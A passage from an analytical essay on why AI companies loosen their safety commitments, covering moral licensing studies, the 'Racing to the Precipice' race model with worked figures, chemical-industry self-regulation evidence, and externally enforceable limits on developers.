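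A newer project by Perkins, Liu and colleagues, *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, has stronger evidence on the mechanism. It combined company records with experiments on managers. When a company exceeded its own target for social performance, its managers thought better of the company and of themselves, and the company then did less good or more harm. Companies that fell short of their targets then did more good or less harm.

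If moral licensing applies to AI safety, a company near the top of a safety ranking should relax and one near the bottom should improve. Meta's low grade improved between 2025 and 2026, but xAI's low grade fell further. Anthropic, usually ranked first, dropped its promise to pause, which fits this pattern. But its most admired act of restraint that winter, refusing the Pentagon's terms, came two days later, so the refusal cannot have licensed the change.

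Beaudoin and colleagues found the opposite effect. They told some managers that the company was known for its social responsibility. Among managers facing temptation, those who had heard this recorded $1.41 million, compared with $1.78 million for the others. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and the first group still recorded far more than people who faced no temptation. But the result suggests that a sincere public commitment may make some employees more careful.

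None of these studies shows that confidence leads people to expose themselves to more temptation. Moral licensing concerns what people feel they have earned, and a manager could feel entitled to a lapse while knowing that she has little self-control. It is therefore best treated as an alternative explanation to restraint bias for lapses at companies that take pride in their ethics.

### When a rival sets the price of restraint

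Restraint becomes more expensive for a company when a rival takes fewer precautions, whereas an ex-smoker does not find cigarettes more tempting when her neighbour starts smoking less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition between developers, all of whom judge their positions correctly.

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
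- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner succeeds with probability s, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- If a rival succeeds, the outcome is worth 1 − e to a team. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

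Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival winning, so this raises its expected payoff by ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.

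While the gain exceeds the cost, every team has a reason to cut further. They stop when the two are equal:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1, two teams and the highest enmity, s is 1/2, so half of all races end in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

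| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and greater enmity raise the danger throughout this table. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is behind can see that it has to take risks to win, and so can a leader that knows a rival is close. In 2013 they thought AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare their models on public tests within days of a release, so they know more about one another, but they still do not know how much work remains.

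Suppose both teams in the two-team race with the highest enmity had promised complete safety beforehand. Each would then choose only half the safety it had promised, without any error of judgement or weakness of will. A team that kept its promise while the other stayed at 1/2 would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 44%. The AI staff who called for a slowdown in July 2026 said that restraint by one company achieves little, and they are right in this example, where it brings a small reduction in risk.

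The model can also show why a company would enter such a race. Suppose a founder is deciding whether to compete with the only existing developer, which has no reason to cut safety while it has no rival. At the highest enmity, staying out is worth 0 to her, because the other team will succeed and she regards that as a disaster. Joining is worth 1/4, because she wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases. If entry is free, joining is better for her than staying out at any enmity above zero, even though she foresees exactly how far her safety standards will fall. Competition alone can therefore lead a company to take on commercial pressure and then lower its standards under it.

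Confidence in one's own restraint could still make the race worse by raising enmity (e), which is a fixed input to the model. A founder who believes that only her company can be trusted with powerful AI will see a rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster. With two teams and no information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to one in two. This can happen even if she is right about herself, as long as she and her rivals distrust each other. OpenAI's abandoned promise to stop competing and help a trustworthy rival would have reduced both the enmity and the number of teams.

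The percentages are not predictions about the real world. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down, whereas actual companies release many AI systems and have customers who pay for reliability. The model does show that a pattern of promises, competition and lapses is not enough by itself to establish a bias.

Hermle and Leicht reach a similar conclusion from how frontier training is funded. It costs billions, which only large technology corporations and major investors can supply. These suppliers have to justify the expense and can always fund a less scrupulous developer instead, so they are unlikely to back a company that might withhold a finished model for altruistic reasons. A safety-minded company therefore has to behave as though it were maximising profit, or it will lose its computing power and, with it, its place at the frontier.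 A clever corporate structure cannot prevent this, because a supplier can move its computers to another company and the researchers will follow them.

They also predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause nineteen months later. But the argument seems too strong as a general rule. Anthropic defied the Pentagon in February 2026 and withheld its best model from general sale in April, yet in May investors gave it another $65 billion. Investors evidently tolerate restraint that costs a company one customer or a few weeks of sales, but no company has yet tested whether they would tolerate a year-long pause.

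If Hermle and Leicht are right, a leader's beliefs matter most when she decides whether her company will depend on outside money, and matter little once it does. A founder who understood this argument and took the money anyway accepted a known risk, but one who understood it and thought her own company would be the exception is much more likely to have shown restraint bias.

### What happens when an industry polices itself

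Others can constrain a company much more firmly than most people allow themselves to be constrained. A board can dismiss the chief executive, a customer can sue over a contract, and a regulator can close a factory. Companies can also set their own rules, alone or through a trade association. The best evidence on how well that works comes from the chemical industry.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 recommended practices that every member had to adopt. Like AI developers that write safety frameworks, members largely set their own targets, and they assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that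 persistently ignored the rules, but by the late 1990s it had never expelled one.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. US law required the facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

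Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After 1990, non-members began cutting their emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members barely sped up. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar facilities, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members in those years, when the industry's total emissions fell by nearly half.

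There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which helped to clean them up. But King and Lenox thought that some companies had used the programme as a smoke screen. When every member displays the same commitment, outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) divides the dangers into adverse selection, in which poor performers join for the cover; moral hazard, in which members slacken after joining; and free riding, in which some companies enjoy the better reputation that others worked for.

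This is direct evidence about promises without penalties, but it tells us almost nothing about confidence. King and Lenox did not ask managers what they expected of themselves, and a heavily polluting company that joins for protection may not overestimate its own restraint. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, observes that trade associations adopted such codes in industries that the public thought unsafe or lacking in self-control. A published code may therefore reflect other people's doubts about an industry more than the industry's confidence in itself. The same could be true of AI safety frameworks.

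King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies run to inspect one another's plants. The institute's standards are also formally voluntary, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs them. The institute has twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear companies were also fewer than the chemical companies in Responsible Care and competed less, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success.

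By 2002 the association had added a compulsory, externally verified security programme to Responsible Care, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes have outside pressure behind them, often use third parties to check compliance, and include a forum for revising the rules.

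AI developers' promises are also harder to check. King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' promises only because the law made every facility report what it released. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable public record exists of how often an AI developer's tests found a possible danger and what its executives then decided.

### Rules a company can rewrite

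A company that writes its own safety policy can also loosen it under commercial pressure. Odysseus guarded against this kind of reversal by putting wax in his sailors' ears, having them tie him to the mast, and telling them beforehand to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The arrangement worked because the sailors did not follow his later orders.

Such a policy can still help. Let C be a company's loss from keeping a limit, and R its loss from dropping it, through embarrassment, resignations and damaged trust. The company will keep the limit as long as C is less than R. A public policy raises R, so the company can keep the limit when the temptation is modest, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards. But however sincerely it adopted the policy, the company will drop the limit when C becomes very large, which is also when the limit is likely to matter most.

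If only an outsider can change a rule, the company can't drop it just because it wants to. Most limits on AI companies fall somewhere between rules of this kind and rules the company can change itself.

| Limit | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Removed |
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI, subject to two attorneys general | Removed, on conditions |
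| The safety conditions that replaced the cap | OpenAI must notify the attorneys general, who can go to court | In force, but little tested |
| California's rule that developers follow their own frameworks | The legislature, though each developer writes its framework | In force |

California's rule requires a developer to follow the framework it has published but allows it to publish a different one. While the law was in force, xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a promise to keep risks "acceptable". The law's small maximum penalty adds little to R. A regulator that can stop a release has far more power over a large developer than one that can only fine it.

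A company could make its own rules harder to undo, for example by requiring six months' public notice before loosening any of them. The delay would outlast most emergencies and give doubters time to object. It would also have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before the standard came into use. But a company that can change its policy can also abolish the notice period, unless another party has the power to refuse.

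The party that restrains a company should have different interests from the people it restrains. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman but could not keep him out when staff who owned shares opposed them, and a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can amend the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If an outsider's rule prevents a chief executive from releasing a model without permission, her overconfidence in her own restraint can be harmless.

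However, outsiders do not always push AI companies towards safety, and the most enforceable obligations these companies have accepted work against it. SoftBank could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure, and Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers even for capacity it does not use. The Pentagon used its power as a customer to demand fewer limits on Claude. A government that can forbid a dangerous release may also be able to compel one, so a company has some reason to keep control of a few decisions.

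We would expect someone who doubted her own restraint to welcome at least some outside rules. Hermle and Leicht report that the largest AI companies privately fought early attempts to regulate them, including the European Union's AI Act and a Californian bill, SB 1047. Restraint bias predicts such resistance, because confident leaders see no need for supervision. But a company that wanted to avoid the expense would resist too. A better test is how a company responds to a law that would only make its existing promise permanent. A company that meant to keep the promise would spend very little extra to comply, so if it objected, it would have to be for another reason, such as losing the freedom to change its mind.
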